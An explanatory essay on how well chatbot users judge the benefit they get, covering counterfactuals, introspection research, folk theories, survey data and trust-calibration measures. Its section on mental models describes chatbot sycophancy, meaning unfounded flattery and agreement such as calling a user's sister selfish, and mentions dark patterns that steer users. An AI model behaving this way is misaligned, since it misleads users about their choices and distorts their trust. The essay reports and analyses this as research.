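# How accurately ordinary users judge whether a chatbot is good for them

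## What it would mean to judge a chatbot correctly

A chatbot is a computer program that holds a conversation in ordinary language. The best known, OpenAI's ChatGPT, had nearly 700 million weekly users in 2025 by the company's own count. People use chatbots for help with work, for advice, and increasingly for comfort and company. Most users eventually decide whether the chatbot does them good, and keep using it or stop accordingly. Psychologists and economists can also measure whether it does them good, and their findings may differ from the user's own judgment.

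Michigan Public's *With therapy hard to get, people lean on AI for mental health* (2025) describes Kristen Johansson, a 32-year-old mother. Her counsellor of five years stopped taking insurance, and the price of a session rose from $30 to $275. Six months later she still had no human therapist. She talked to ChatGPT every day and paid $20 a month to remove the time limits. She says that she does not feel judged or rushed, that the chatbot helps her back to sleep if a bad dream wakes her, and that it has helped her in ways human therapists could not.

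For that to be true, Johansson must be better off than she would have been without the chatbot. Without it, she might have kept seeing her counsellor, relied more on friends, or had nobody to talk to. She compares it with therapists, but she can no longer afford them, so the more useful comparison for the choice she faces is the same six months with neither a therapist nor a chatbot. Researchers call what would have happened instead a counterfactual, and neither Johansson nor anyone else can observe hers.

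### Rating, believing, staying

Johansson makes three judgements. She rates the conversations (no judging, no rushing), she believes that they have improved her life, and she has decided to go on paying for them. Smith, Whalley and Wilcox (2021) distinguish the same three kinds of judgement in *Are Participants Good Evaluators?*, their study of how well people on American job programmes can assess what the programmes did for them. A satisfaction rating concerns only quality, while a belief about benefit involves comparing one's life with how it would otherwise have gone. Staying or dropping out also reflects a judgement, but observers can only infer it from behaviour.

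These judgements can differ for the same user. A user may enjoy every conversation but remain as lonely as before. Another may think the chatbot does little for him but still open it every evening out of habit. A student may find a chatbot tutor tiresome but learn a lot from it.

They are also judged by different standards. If Johansson says a conversation was soothing, it is hard to see what could prove her wrong. Her belief that it has helped is a claim about cause and effect, which the facts can contradict. Her decision to stay depends on whether the benefit outweighs what she gives up, including the $20 and the hours. That decision can be right even when the belief behind it is very wrong. For example, someone who thinks she gains enormously, but in fact gains a little and gives up almost nothing, is right to continue.

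### True effect and perceived effect

A little notation makes the belief testable. Let Y_i(1) stand for how person i fares over some period with the chatbot, and Y_i(0) for how the same person would fare over the same period without it, with higher numbers meaning better. The true effect of the chatbot on that person is

T_i = Y_i(1) − Y_i(0).

The perceived effect, P_i, is the difference the person believes the chatbot has made. Suppose Johansson's well-being is 60 on a 100-point scale and would have been 52 without ChatGPT (both numbers are invented). Then T is 8. If she thinks it would have been 40, P is 20, and she overestimates the benefit by 12 points.

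A chatbot has a separate effect, T, on each outcome. It might improve a user's mood but weaken her writing, or take up time she used to spend with friends. Judging whether it is good for her overall requires deciding how much each outcome matters, which no experiment can settle. The user has the final say on that, but she can be wrong about the effects themselves.

Accuracy across a group of users has two parts. Average error is the mean of P minus the mean of T; if it is positive, the group overrates the benefit. Discrimination is how far the users who report more benefit are also those who gain more, which could be measured by the correlation between P_i and T_i. A group can do well on one and very badly on the other, as four invented users show.

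| User | With chatbot, Y(1) | Without, Y(0) | True effect, T | Perceived effect, P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 62 | 54 | +8 | −2 |
| Ben | 50 | 46 | +4 | 0 |
| Chloe | 58 | 58 | 0 | +4 |
| Dev | 47 | 51 | −4 | +6 |
| Mean | 54.25 | 52.25 | +2 | +2 |

All four users misjudge what the chatbot does for them, but the bottom row hides this because their average error is zero. Discrimination is worse than absent, since the users who gain most report the least benefit. If each of them keeps the chatbot only when P is above zero, Ana and Ben will give up a chatbot that was helping them, while Chloe and Dev will keep one that does them no good or some harm.

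Conversely, if all four had overrated the benefit by exactly five points, the average error would be large, but discrimination would be perfect because their reports would still rank them correctly by how much they gain. All four would stay, but only Dev would be making a mistake. So the size of the average error is a poor indicator of how many people make the wrong choice.

### Why most studies test users as a group

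Nobody can fill in both of the first two columns of that table for a real person, because each person lives through only one of them. Random assignment still lets us estimate the averages. If a coin toss decides who gets the chatbot, the two groups in a large enough trial will be alike on average in age, mood, motives and everything else, including how they would fare with no chatbot. The average for the group without the chatbot then estimates the mean of Y(0) for everybody, and the average for the group with it estimates the mean of Y(1). The difference between them estimates the mean of T, because the mean of a set of differences equals the difference between the means. A large trial on people like Ana, Ben, Chloe and Dev would produce group averages close to 54.25 and 52.25, a benefit of about 2 points. That average would be correct, but Dev could not learn from it that his own figure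 was −4.

A British trial shows both the strength of the method and this limit. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, assigned 2,302 people at random to a 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Most talked about a problem with their health, career or relationships, and a control group talked about hobbies. Two to three weeks later the researchers asked everyone, "Did the advice you followed make you feel better?" and also gave them standard questionnaires on mood and well-being. The question captures something close to P. The comparison of questionnaire scores between groups estimates the mean of T, here the effect of personal advice over and above a chat about hobbies with the same chatbot. (The trial had no group without a chatbot, so it cannot say what either conversation did compared with none.)

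People who had followed the advice rated its value about one point higher on a five-point scale than people who had not, and the gap was the same among those who had only discussed hobbies. At follow-up, the advice group's well-being was no different from the control group's.

An average of zero can hide people who got worse, so the researchers counted them. In each group, 6 to 8 per cent of participants had a meaningful rise in symptoms of depression or anxiety, with little difference between the groups. Someone whose depression score rose after taking a chatbot's advice could reasonably suspect the advice, but a similar share of people got worse after talking about their hobbies. These similar shares don't prove that the advice harmed nobody, because it might have worsened some people's symptoms while preventing a rise in as many others.

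Discrimination is even harder to test. Researchers cannot observe T_i, and they also cannot divide the control group into people who would have reported a large benefit and people who would have reported a small one, because only people who have used the chatbot can say what it did for them. Smith and colleagues partly got round this by using three randomised trials of American employment and welfare programmes to estimate how the effect varied between kinds of participant, then checking whether the kinds who gained more also reported gaining more. In two of the trials they found essentially no relation. In the third they found a modest one, mainly among older participants, and they suspect that a better-worded question explains the improvement. Subgroup estimates are imprecise, which pulls any correlation towards zero, so participants may have known somewhat more than these results suggest,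 but they still did poorly at judging something as concrete as a job programme.

Medicine has a trial design that comes closer to measuring a treatment's effect on one person. In an n-of-1 trial, the same patient is repeatedly assigned at random to get the treatment or not. Howard, Wood and colleagues (2021), in *Side Effect Patterns in a Crossover Trial*, recruited 60 people who had given up statins, a common type of cholesterol-lowering drug, because of intolerable side effects. Each received twelve monthly bottles in random order, four of statins, four of identical dummy pills and four empty, and scored their symptoms daily on a phone. A doctor can then go through the scores with one patient and compare that patient's own months. The design would be awkward to apply to chatbots, because a skill, habit or attachment formed in a month with the chatbot carries over into the month without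 it, and it is difficult to imagine a dummy chatbot that a user would mistake for the real one.

### Knowing how one feels and knowing why

In most trials of chatbots, Y comes from questionnaires. The UCLA Loneliness Scale measures how often a person feels left out, isolated or short of companionship. The Patient Health Questionnaire (PHQ) measures how often low mood, loss of interest and other symptoms of depression have troubled someone over the past two weeks. The Generalised Anxiety Disorder scale (GAD) covers nervousness and worry in the same way. Both have two-question versions, the PHQ-2 and GAD-2, on which a score of 3 or more out of 6 suggests a possible disorder. The WHO-5 measures well-being by how much of the past two weeks a person has felt cheerful, calm, active, rested and interested in daily life. To compare results across scales, researchers often divide the difference between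 two groups by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's scores spread. The result is called d, and a d of about 0.2 is small by convention.

All of these are self-reports, but Johansson's word can be better evidence of how lonely she is than of whether ChatGPT helps her. On a loneliness scale she reports only her own state, while "It has helped me" is a claim about ChatGPT's effect on her.

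*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) makes the classic case for treating knowledge of a feeling differently from knowledge of its cause. It grants that people know their own sensations, and know their emotions and evaluations better than any observer does, but argues that they often lack access to the process that produced them. In one study, 52 shoppers compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings and picked the best. They chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most, but explained their choices by talking about the stockings. None mentioned position as a reason, and nearly all denied it when an interviewer suggested it.

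Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people asked what caused their response name whatever would plausibly produce it, rather than finding the cause by looking inward. In an experiment by Nisbett and Bellows, women read a job applicant's file in which the researchers had varied five details, such as her looks and whether she had spilled coffee at the interview. The readers then said how far each detail had swayed them. Their reports matched the actual influences almost perfectly for judgments of the applicant's intelligence, with a correlation of 0.94, but the correlation was −0.31 for how much they liked her. People who guessed the effects of such details without seeing the file were about as accurate as the readers on both judgments.

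The theory also predicts that people will be right when the real cause is noticeable and plausible and there are few other plausible causes. A chatbot that someone talks to every night is noticeable, and it is a plausible source of comfort, but there are many others, such as better sleep or a quieter month at work. And feedback rarely corrects a wrong guess. Nisbett and Wilson give the example of an insomniac who blames stress for his poor sleep. When he sleeps well in the most stressful week of his life, he concludes that the stress must have worn him out.

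Their paper has had many critics, some of whom reanalysed the job-applicant data and found signs of self-knowledge in it. The most thorough recent challenge is by Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*. In studies with a total of 1,144 people, some participants made a hundred choices between homes to rent or films to watch, then reported how much weight they had given to each feature. The researchers used a statistical model to estimate the actual weights from the choices. On average, the reported and estimated weights correlated at 0.80 or higher for homes and 0.57 for films, and participants reported their weights more accurately than observers who had seen all their choices could. This is good evidence that a user can say why she picked one chatbot over another, but it doesn't show that she can say how six months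 of using it affected her loneliness, which depends on events in her life as well as on a decision she remembers making.

The statin patients judged correctly how they felt but were wrong about the cause. On a scale from 0 to 100, their symptoms averaged 8.0 in months without tablets, 15.4 on the dummy pills and 16.3 on statins. They were right that they felt worse when they took the tablets, but they blamed the drug, and about 90 per cent of the worsening also occurred on the dummy pills. In *Statin treatment and muscle symptoms*, a similar trial with 200 patients, muscle symptoms were no worse on statins than on placebo. Howard, Wood and Francis (2022) stress in *Why Do I Get Side Effects?* that such patients describe their symptoms correctly. A chatbot user could similarly misjudge the cause of an improvement. Someone who has felt better since she began typing out her worries at night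 may be right that she feels better and that the habit helps, while the chatbot's replies contribute nothing.

### Judging by how life has gone since

A user who knows her own state knows Y_i(1), but for an accurate P_i she also needs a fair idea of Y_i(0), her state without the chatbot. How well people can estimate a counterfactual seems to depend on the outcome. In *Can Business Owners form Accurate Counterfactuals?*, McKenzie surveyed entrants in a business-plan competition whose winners received about $50,000 each. The losers judged fairly well how much winning would have raised their chance of running a firm, but greatly overestimated how much it would have helped the firm grow. Jakiela reports that young people in an African programme of cash grants and training held remarkably accurate beliefs about its effect on their occupations. Whether someone has a firm or a particular job is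 a plain fact with few possible values, unlike mood. In *Forecasting feelings*, by Totterdell, Parkinson and colleagues, 30 people forecast their own moods for two weeks, and the forecasts explained less than a tenth of the day-to-day variation. A user who tries to work out how she would have felt without the chatbot faces a similar task, though an easier one, because she knows what happened that day.

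Most people probably use an outcome-based rule of thumb, judging a chatbot by how they have felt, or how their life has gone, since they started using it. Participants in job programmes appear to reason this way. *Are Program Participants Good Evaluators?*, a paper by Smith, Whalley and Wilcox on a trial of one such programme, found that participants' verdicts had no relation to the programme's estimated effects but did follow the change in their own circumstances from before the programme to after it.

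The rule puts "before" in the place of "without". Write B_i for how the person was faring before the chatbot. What the rule measures is then

Y_i(1) − B_i = T_i + (Y_i(0) − B_i).

The term in brackets is the change that would have happened anyway. If Johansson's invented score had been 45 when she started, the rule would attribute 15 points to ChatGPT, although ChatGPT caused only 8 of them and the other 7 would have come without it. The rule gives the right answer when the term in brackets is close to zero.

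This rule has a good deal in its favor. Users know what they wanted from the chatbot, which may be something no questionnaire covers, such as getting back to sleep at three in the morning. They also see far more of their own lives than a researcher who sends them two surveys a few weeks apart. Nobody is going to run a trial on Johansson alone, so she can only choose between this rule and some other guess.

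Some users can judge fairly well how they would have fared without a chatbot. Kevin Lynch, a 71-year-old retired project manager in the same NPR article, carried by Michigan Public, had long frozen up or said the wrong thing in arguments with his wife. Individual and couples therapy had helped a little, but then he had slipped back. He began giving ChatGPT examples of conversations that had gone badly and practising other replies, and he says he can now slow down in the moment. A pattern that had outlasted two rounds of therapy was unlikely to disappear by itself in the same few months, so his earlier behaviour is a decent guide to how he would have behaved without ChatGPT. Johansson's starting point was the aftermath of losing the counsellor who had helped her through her mother's death and a divorce. Distress tends to ease from its worst point whatever a person does, and ordinary changes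 in mood can obscure a small effect, so her improvement is much weaker evidence than his that the chatbot helped.

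## What people believe about chatbots before they judge them

Lynch has to judge a reply that ChatGPT suggests before he finds out how his wife takes it, and what he looks for depends on what he thinks ChatGPT is. He will ask whether the advice is sound if he thinks of ChatGPT as a reference book, but he may care more about whether it is on his side if he thinks of it as a friend. Psychologists call this kind of working idea a mental model. For a chatbot, it includes some notion of what the chatbot is, how it produces its answers and what, if anything, it wants.

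Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that her sister forgot her birthday, and it replies that she has every right to feel hurt and that her sister sounds selfish. If she sees the chatbot as a tool, she will look for factual errors, but the reply contains few facts to check. If she sees it as a friend, she will look for warmth and find plenty. If she sees it as a neutral machine, she may take the remark about her sister as impartial. None of these beliefs gives her an obvious reason to wonder whether the chatbot would have sided with her sister if her sister had described the dispute instead.

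Researchers use the word sycophancy for a chatbot's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate a user without good grounds. Companies train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their replies, and if people give higher ratings to replies that agree with them, training makes agreement more common. A chatbot can therefore be biased towards agreeing with the woman even if, as she believes, it wants nothing.

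### Folk theories

Few users have studied how chatbots work, but most have some idea of how they do. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) calls such ideas folk theories, meaning intuitive explanations, often partial and unspoken, that people use to make sense of a technology and decide how to interact with it. (A large language model, or LLM, is the kind of system that produces a chatbot's text.) "Folk" describes the style of explanation, so an engineer can hold a folk theory alongside a technical one.

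Users differ in how they explain a chatbot's flattery. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025) examines how people respond to "dark patterns" in chatbots, meaning features that steer users in ways that may not serve them. Some participants took flattering or authoritative replies as the system's attempts to persuade them. Others insisted that it was only predicting text and had no aims. The researchers argue that these beliefs affect both how easily a chatbot can steer people and whether they notice. The second group described the mechanism more accurately, since a language model does build its replies by predicting what comes next. But knowing this gives little protection to someone who concludes that text written without intent cannot influence them.

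Folk theories also affect how users react to a chatbot's mistakes. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) describes work by Rapp, Di Lodovico and Di Caro on users' reactions to chatbot nonsense. Users with a background in computer science, or long experience of chatbots, treated the nonsense as an error and carried on. Novices thought the model had produced it of its own accord, found it uncanny and became more afraid of AI in general. A novice might well give up a useful chatbot after one strange reply that an experienced user would ignore.

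### Tools, friends and minds

For *From tools to thieves* (2025), researchers collected the public's metaphors for AI and scored them for warmth and competence. The vast majority scored positive on both. One person compared AI to "a wise old friend" and another to a fairy godmother, although the collection also includes a "shoddy thief" and a turtle trying to run like a rabbit.

When asked directly, more people call chatbots a "tool" than a "friend". In April and May 2025, the non-profit Common Sense Media surveyed 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17. It found that 72 per cent had used AI companions and about half saw the bots as "tools rather than friends", according to The Star's *A third of teens prefer AI 'companions' to people, survey shows* (2025).

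Adults gave similar answers a year later. Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) covers 1,000 American adults who had used a chatbot in the past six months for some social or personal purpose, even if only for entertainment. Of these users, 31 per cent considered their AI a friend, 53 per cent did not, and 15 per cent said it was more complicated than that.

Some people who do not call AI a friend still believe it understands them unusually well. In the same survey, 43 per cent agreed that AI understands them as a person, 36 per cent that it cares about their well-being, and 39 per cent that it understands them better than most people do. More people held that last belief than called AI a friend, so at least 8 per cent of the sample held it without calling AI a friend.

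It is hard to know how literally to take such answers. One respondent wrote that AI does not care about them but is "good at making me feel like it does". Someone else with the same experience might tick "agree". Other users seem to mean it literally. In the written answers that the Imagining the Digital Future Center published separately, one person said they trust AI "because he's completely aware of who I am".

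Some people think a chatbot may have experiences. Colombatto and Fleming (2024), in *Folk psychological attributions of consciousness to large language models*, asked 300 Americans how capable ChatGPT was of conscious experience. About two thirds thought it had at least some capacity, and people who used it more tended to rate its capacity higher. The survey dates from an early stage of chatbot use, and it doesn't show whether using ChatGPT leads people to see a mind in it or seeing a mind in it leads them to use it more.

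These beliefs affect how much weight a user gives a reassuring reply. If a friend who cares about you and knows you well says that your plan is fine, that is some evidence that it is, since she would probably have spoken up otherwise. A user who believes that a chatbot cares will naturally reason the same way. But if the chatbot would have approved of nearly any plan, its approval is almost no evidence that the plan is good.

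### One chatbot, several descriptions

Surveys cannot separate the effect of a belief from the effect of the conversations that produced it, but experiments can, by giving people different beliefs about the same chatbot. The best-known example is *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI* (Pataranutaporn, Liu and colleagues, 2023), which recruited 310 people to try a chatbot for mental health support. The researchers randomly assigned participants to be told that the chatbot had caring motives, manipulative motives or no motives. Within each group, half talked to a program based on GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, and half to a version of ELIZA, a rule-based program from the 1960s.

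People who expected a caring chatbot rated it as more trustworthy, empathetic and effective, although the program was the same. After the conversation, 88 per cent of the "caring" group and 79 per cent of the "no motives" group believed what the researchers had told them about the chatbot, but only 44 per cent of the "manipulative" group did. Perhaps people find it hard to believe a warning about manipulation after a polite conversation about their troubles. If so, users will keep a favourable first impression more easily than a suspicious one.

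The conversations also diverged depending on what people expected, more so with GPT-3 than with ELIZA. People who expected warmth wrote more warmly, and GPT-3 replied in kind, which seemed to confirm their expectations. Their higher ratings were therefore partly a response to a better conversation, which they had helped create.

A later experiment, *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute to Them* (2025), showed one group of participants a video that presented language models as machines. Its narrator explained that they "simply predict what word comes next". Others saw the models presented as companions, which led them to attribute more mental capacities to the models. This supports the broader idea that a short description can change a user's mental model, but unlike the 2023 study, the experiment did not give participants a story about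 a particular chatbot's motives.

### How expecting a benefit can produce one

Expecting a chatbot to help can make a user report a benefit she hasn't had, but it can also make her better off. In the invented figures for Johansson, ChatGPT improved her well-being by 8 points, but she thought it had improved it by 20. High hopes could explain the extra 12 points by making her underestimate how well off she would be without ChatGPT, but they would not have improved her well-being.

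Suppose her hope also changes how she behaves. She writes more openly, tries the suggestions, and goes to bed calmer, knowing she can get help if she wakes. That might raise her well-being with ChatGPT by another 3 points, bringing the true effect to 11. She would be right that having the chatbot makes her better off, but she might still be wrong about what ChatGPT itself contributes, because another chatbot she believed in as much might have helped her equally. Expectations had the opposite effect on the statin patients, who felt worse even on dummy pills.

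When a trial compares people who get a chatbot with people on a waiting list, the difference between the groups includes the effect of the chatbot's replies, the effect of hoping to be helped, and any tendency to report a better mood after a treatment one believes in. Any real improvement that comes from expecting help is part of the benefit for someone deciding whether to use a chatbot. It mostly cancels out for someone choosing between two chatbots, so a trial that compares two believable chatbots is more useful to them. The British advice trial came closer to this second design because both groups talked to GPT-4o, although people may hope for more from advice than from a chat about hobbies.

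Expectations also influence who becomes a user. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 American adults. Among adults more excited than concerned about the growing use of AI, 60 per cent used chatbots for health information, compared with 21 per cent of those who were more concerned. Of all those users, 95 per cent found the information at least somewhat helpful. That figure would probably be lower if more of the concerned group had tried chatbots for this purpose, though good experiences may partly explain the excitement.

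### What people expect for others and report for themselves

The same June 2026 Pew survey contains the best recent evidence on what Americans expect chatbots to do for people in distress. Pew asked whether chatbots "do more to help or hurt people" who turn to them for support with loneliness, depression and stress (Pew Research Center, *American Trends Panel Wave 195*, 2026). For loneliness, twice as many people chose "hurt" as "help".

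Users describe much less dramatic effects on themselves. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports an earlier Pew survey, from February, of 5,119 adults. The 2,605 chatbot users among them said whether using chatbots helped or hurt "how happy you are" and "your relationships with other people".

| Who or what the answers are about | Who answered | Help (%) | Hurt (%) | Neither (%) | Not sure (%) |
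|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People using chatbots for loneliness | All adults | 19 | 39 | 14 | 27 |
| People using chatbots for depression | All adults | 17 | 36 | 14 | 33 |
| People using chatbots for stress | All adults | 22 | 29 | 18 | 31 |
| One's own happiness | Chatbot users | 16 | 9 | 74 | Not offered |
| One's own relationships | Chatbot users | 13 | 15 | 72 | Not offered |

Users mostly say that chatbots make no difference to their happiness or relationships, though slightly more say chatbots harm their relationships than say they help. Verasight's smaller survey, *For many users, AI chatbots don't change their sense of social connection* (2026), had a similar result. Of 504 American adults, 47 per cent reported no change, 16 per cent a worse sense of connection and 10 per cent a better one. Another 26 per cent had never used a chatbot.

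Young people who turn to AI for company also give middling answers. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) describes a survey of about 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, conducted by the polling firm Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital. A third had used AI as a companion. In most countries, a medium rating of that companionship was more common than either a high or a low one, but almost half of the Australians with AI companions gave a high rating, compared with 12 per cent in Poland. The chatbots themselves probably don't differ that much between the two countries. Different expectations of a companion may explain some of the gap, as may national habits in answering surveys. Those who used AI for company were also lonelier on average, but the researchers stress that they cannot tell whether the loneliness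 came first.

### The third-person effect

People might expect chatbots to harm others more than themselves because they tend to believe that messages influence others more than them. The sociologist W. Phillips Davison described this tendency in *The Third-Person Effect in Communication* (1983). In one of his examples, Japanese planes dropped leaflets on Iwo Jima telling Black American soldiers not to risk their lives in a white man's war. There was no sign that the leaflets had swayed the soldiers, but their white officers were alarmed, and the army withdrew the unit the next day.

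The table may not be an example of this, even though its answers are gloomy about other people and calm about oneself, because the two sets of answers are about different kinds of use. Only 8 per cent of the users in the February survey went to chatbots for companionship, and 20 per cent for emotional support or advice. A man who uses ChatGPT for spreadsheets can be right that it does nothing for his happiness and that it hurts lonely people. If chatbots harmed everyone who used them for companionship and nobody else, only 8 per cent of users would have any harm to report. The answer options also differed. People who had no idea could say so when asked about others, but may have settled for "neither" when asked about themselves.

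A better test compares answers from the same people. In the February survey, 40 per cent of adults expected AI to have a negative impact on society over the next 20 years, and 31 per cent expected a negative impact on themselves. Only 16 per cent expected a positive impact on society, while 23 per cent expected one on themselves. The gap was wider among companion users in the Imagining the Digital Future Center's survey. A majority predicted that AI would increase isolation and loneliness in society, but only 7 per cent said their own chatbot sometimes made them feel lonely.

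Both gaps are in the direction Davison's theory predicts, and the second cannot come from a difference between users and non-users, because everyone in that sample was a user. But both gaps could have other explanations. AI could harm society through lost jobs or false news without anyone being more easily influenced than the respondent. Chatbots could also make society lonelier by taking up evenings that people used to spend together, even if no single conversation left anyone feeling lonely.

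Some users also see themselves as vulnerable. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) found that 39 per cent of American chatbot users thought they were growing too dependent on chatbots for answers, and 22 per cent had felt manipulated. In the same survey, 55 per cent of adults were not confident that other people would keep the ability to think critically.

Users and non-users may know different things about chatbots. If non-users hear about them mainly from news reports of suicides and delusions, they will expect harm, while users can draw on hundreds of uneventful conversations. If so, the groups who use chatbots most should be the most hopeful about them. The age figures in *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness* (2026), also by Kikuchi and colleagues, only partly support this idea. Adults under 30 are more likely than older adults to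 use chatbots for emotional support, yet 49 per cent of them said that chatbots do more to hurt people who use them for loneliness, against 32 per cent of people aged 65 and over.

Part of that difference arises because older people were so often unsure. Among people who did not answer "not sure" or "neither", 32 per cent of the under-30s and 26 per cent of the over-65s chose "help" for loneliness, a small difference. For stress, the shares were 48 per cent and 33 per cent. Familiarity may make people more hopeful about using a chatbot for stress, but it seems to have little effect on their view of using one for loneliness.

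Non-users cannot account for all the pessimism either. In February, at most about four in ten adults under 30 said they did not use chatbots. Even if all of them had chosen "hurt" for loneliness, about 9 per cent of the age group would still have to be chatbot users who chose it too.

People who use chatbots for other purposes may also learn little about using them for loneliness. Among all adults, 4 per cent use chatbots for companionship and 10 per cent for emotional support, so around nine in ten of the people who answered Pew's question were judging something they had not tried. Their inexperience and the difference in the kinds of use probably explain more of the gap in the table than the third-person effect does, although companion users' answers suggest that the effect plays some part.

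To measure this properly, a pollster would have to ask people who talk to chatbots when they are lonely to rate, on the same scale, how doing so affects their own loneliness and that of others who use chatbots in the same way. A gap between the two ratings would show that they think themselves different from other users, but not which rating was wrong, because they might be exaggerating the harm to others or missing the harm to themselves.

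## Whether users know when to trust the answers and how well they are performing

When a user thinks a chatbot has solved a physics problem, a researcher can check that judgement against the correct answer, but there is no such answer to check against when a user says a chatbot makes them less lonely. Quizzes, exams and timed work therefore offer the most direct evidence on how well users judge chatbots. Some of these judgements are also simpler than Johansson's, because a user deciding whether an answer is right need not imagine what would have happened without the chatbot.

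### Measuring trust calibration

Trust calibration is how closely a user's confidence in a system, or reliance on it, matches its reliability. A user who feels 80 per cent sure of each of a hundred answers is well calibrated if 80 of them are right. If only 60 are right, she trusts the chatbot too much, and if 95 are right, she trusts it too little.

A common measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). The researcher sorts the answers into bins according to how confident the user was, then compares her average confidence in each bin with the share of its answers that were right. The ECE is the average of these gaps, with more weight for bins that hold more answers:

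ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |conf_b − acc_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b, N is the total number of answers, conf_b is the user's average confidence in that bin, and acc_b is the share of answers in that bin that were right. In an invented example, a user reads 20 answers and says how sure she is of each.

| Her confidence | Answers | Right | Share right | Gap (points) | Gap × share of all answers |
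|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 7 | 70% | 20 | 10 |
| 70% | 6 | 3 | 50% | 20 | 6 |
| 40% | 4 | 2 | 50% | 10 | 2 |

Her ECE is 10 + 6 + 2 = 18 percentage points. Her average confidence was 74 per cent and the chatbot was right 60 per cent of the time, so on average she trusted it too much by 14 points. The ECE is larger because it adds the 2 points for her excessive doubt about the four answers in the bottom row, instead of subtracting them.

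A user can have a perfect ECE without being able to tell right answers from wrong ones. If this user had said "60 per cent" for all 20 answers, her ECE would be zero, but she would have been just as confident in the eight wrong answers as in the 12 right ones. A second measure, the area under the curve (AUC), is the chance that she has more confidence in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Her 12 right and eight wrong answers make 96 pairs. She was more confident in the right answer in 41 pairs, less confident in 21 and equally confident in 34, so her AUC is (41 + 17) / 96, or about 0.60.

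### Telling right answers from wrong ones

Real users do about as well as this invented one. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues showed 301 Americans answers from three language models, each with an explanation. Some participants saw multiple-choice questions on academic subjects and others saw trivia. For each of 40 questions, participants estimated the probability that the model's answer was right. The researchers also extracted the model's confidence, which is the probability it internally assigned to the answer. Chatbots don't normally display this number.

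When participants read the models' ordinary explanations, they distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones with an AUC between 0.59 and 0.60. The models' internal confidence scored between 0.75 and 0.78 on the same task. It therefore contained useful information about which answers were likely to be wrong, but the explanations conveyed little of it to participants.

Participants were also overconfident overall on the multiple-choice questions, but this may partly reflect how the questions were chosen. The researchers selected questions that covered the whole range of model confidence, so the models were right on only 50 to 63 per cent of them. Someone who expects a chatbot to be right nine times in ten might be correct about the questions she usually asks and still look badly overconfident here. The low AUC is harder to explain this way, because it doesn't depend on how many answers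 are wrong.

In a second experiment, the researchers varied the length of the explanations and how much certainty they expressed. Longer explanations made participants more confident in the answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The AUC for this was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 when the model gave only its answer and a phrase such as "I am not sure", a difference that could be due to chance.

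People trusted an answer less when the model expressed doubt. When the researchers considered only cases where the wording matched the model's internal confidence, participants were better at judging how often the model was right (measured by ECE) and at telling its right answers from its wrong ones (measured by AUC). However, their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate. Most of them knew little about the subjects, so they could learn that the chatbot was probably wrong without knowing which answer was right. They chose the model's answer 82 per cent of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right in 33 per cent of cases, while the model had been right in 39 per cent of the same cases.

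A physicist would presumably be better at judging a chatbot's answers about physics, but people often consult a chatbot because they don't know the answer, and then they have little to judge the response by except how it reads.

The models in this experiment are old, and current ones make fewer mistakes on questions like these. Identifying the remaining mistakes is still difficult, even with access to the model's internals. According to *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026), the AUC of models' own confidence mostly falls between 0.70 and 0.85 on realistic factual questions. In the paper's example, a model that gets a quarter of its answers wrong could reduce its error rate to 5 per cent by withholding doubtful answers, but it would also withhold more than half of its correct ones. A chatbot that displayed its confidence would help users decide what to check,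 but they would still check many correct answers and miss some wrong ones.

### Estimating one's own score

When users solve a problem with a chatbot, they have to judge work that is partly their own and partly the chatbot's. Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024), in *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, gave 246 Americans 20 logic problems from the entrance test for American law schools. ChatGPT was open beside each problem, and participants had to consult it at least once for each. On average, they got 13.0 right but believed they had got 16.5.

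They also estimated how many they would have solved without ChatGPT, which makes it possible to work out a perceived effect. Their average guess was 11.6, so they credited ChatGPT with 4.9 extra points. An earlier sample of 3,543 people who did the same problems unaided averaged 9.5, which puts the measured effect at about 3.5 points. Participants therefore overrated the benefit by about 1.4 points, much less than they overrated their score. They were too optimistic about both halves of the comparison, and most of the error cancelled out. (The unaided sample came from a different study, so the measured effect is approximate.)

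A second study, with 452 people, had its own group without ChatGPT and offered a bonus for accurate self-estimates.

| Group | Actual score | Estimated score | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| With ChatGPT | 13.3 | 17.1 | 3.8 |
| Without ChatGPT | 9.7 | 13.6 | 3.9 |
| Difference | 3.6 | 3.5 | |

In a study by Fernandes and colleagues, people overestimated their performance by just as much without ChatGPT as with it, although the researchers emphasise the overestimation among AI users. People who used ChatGPT scored higher, and their estimates were higher by almost exactly the same amount. Neither group could tell very well which of their own answers were right, with an AUC of 0.62 with ChatGPT and 0.61 without.

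The source of the error may still have changed. In the first study, 59 per cent of participants described relying heavily on ChatGPT, often by pasting in the question and accepting the reply. On average, participants thought ChatGPT alone would have solved 17.7 of the problems, but it solved 13.7. Someone who copies answers from a system she believes is nearly always right will expect a high score, so her overestimate is more a mistake about the chatbot than about herself.

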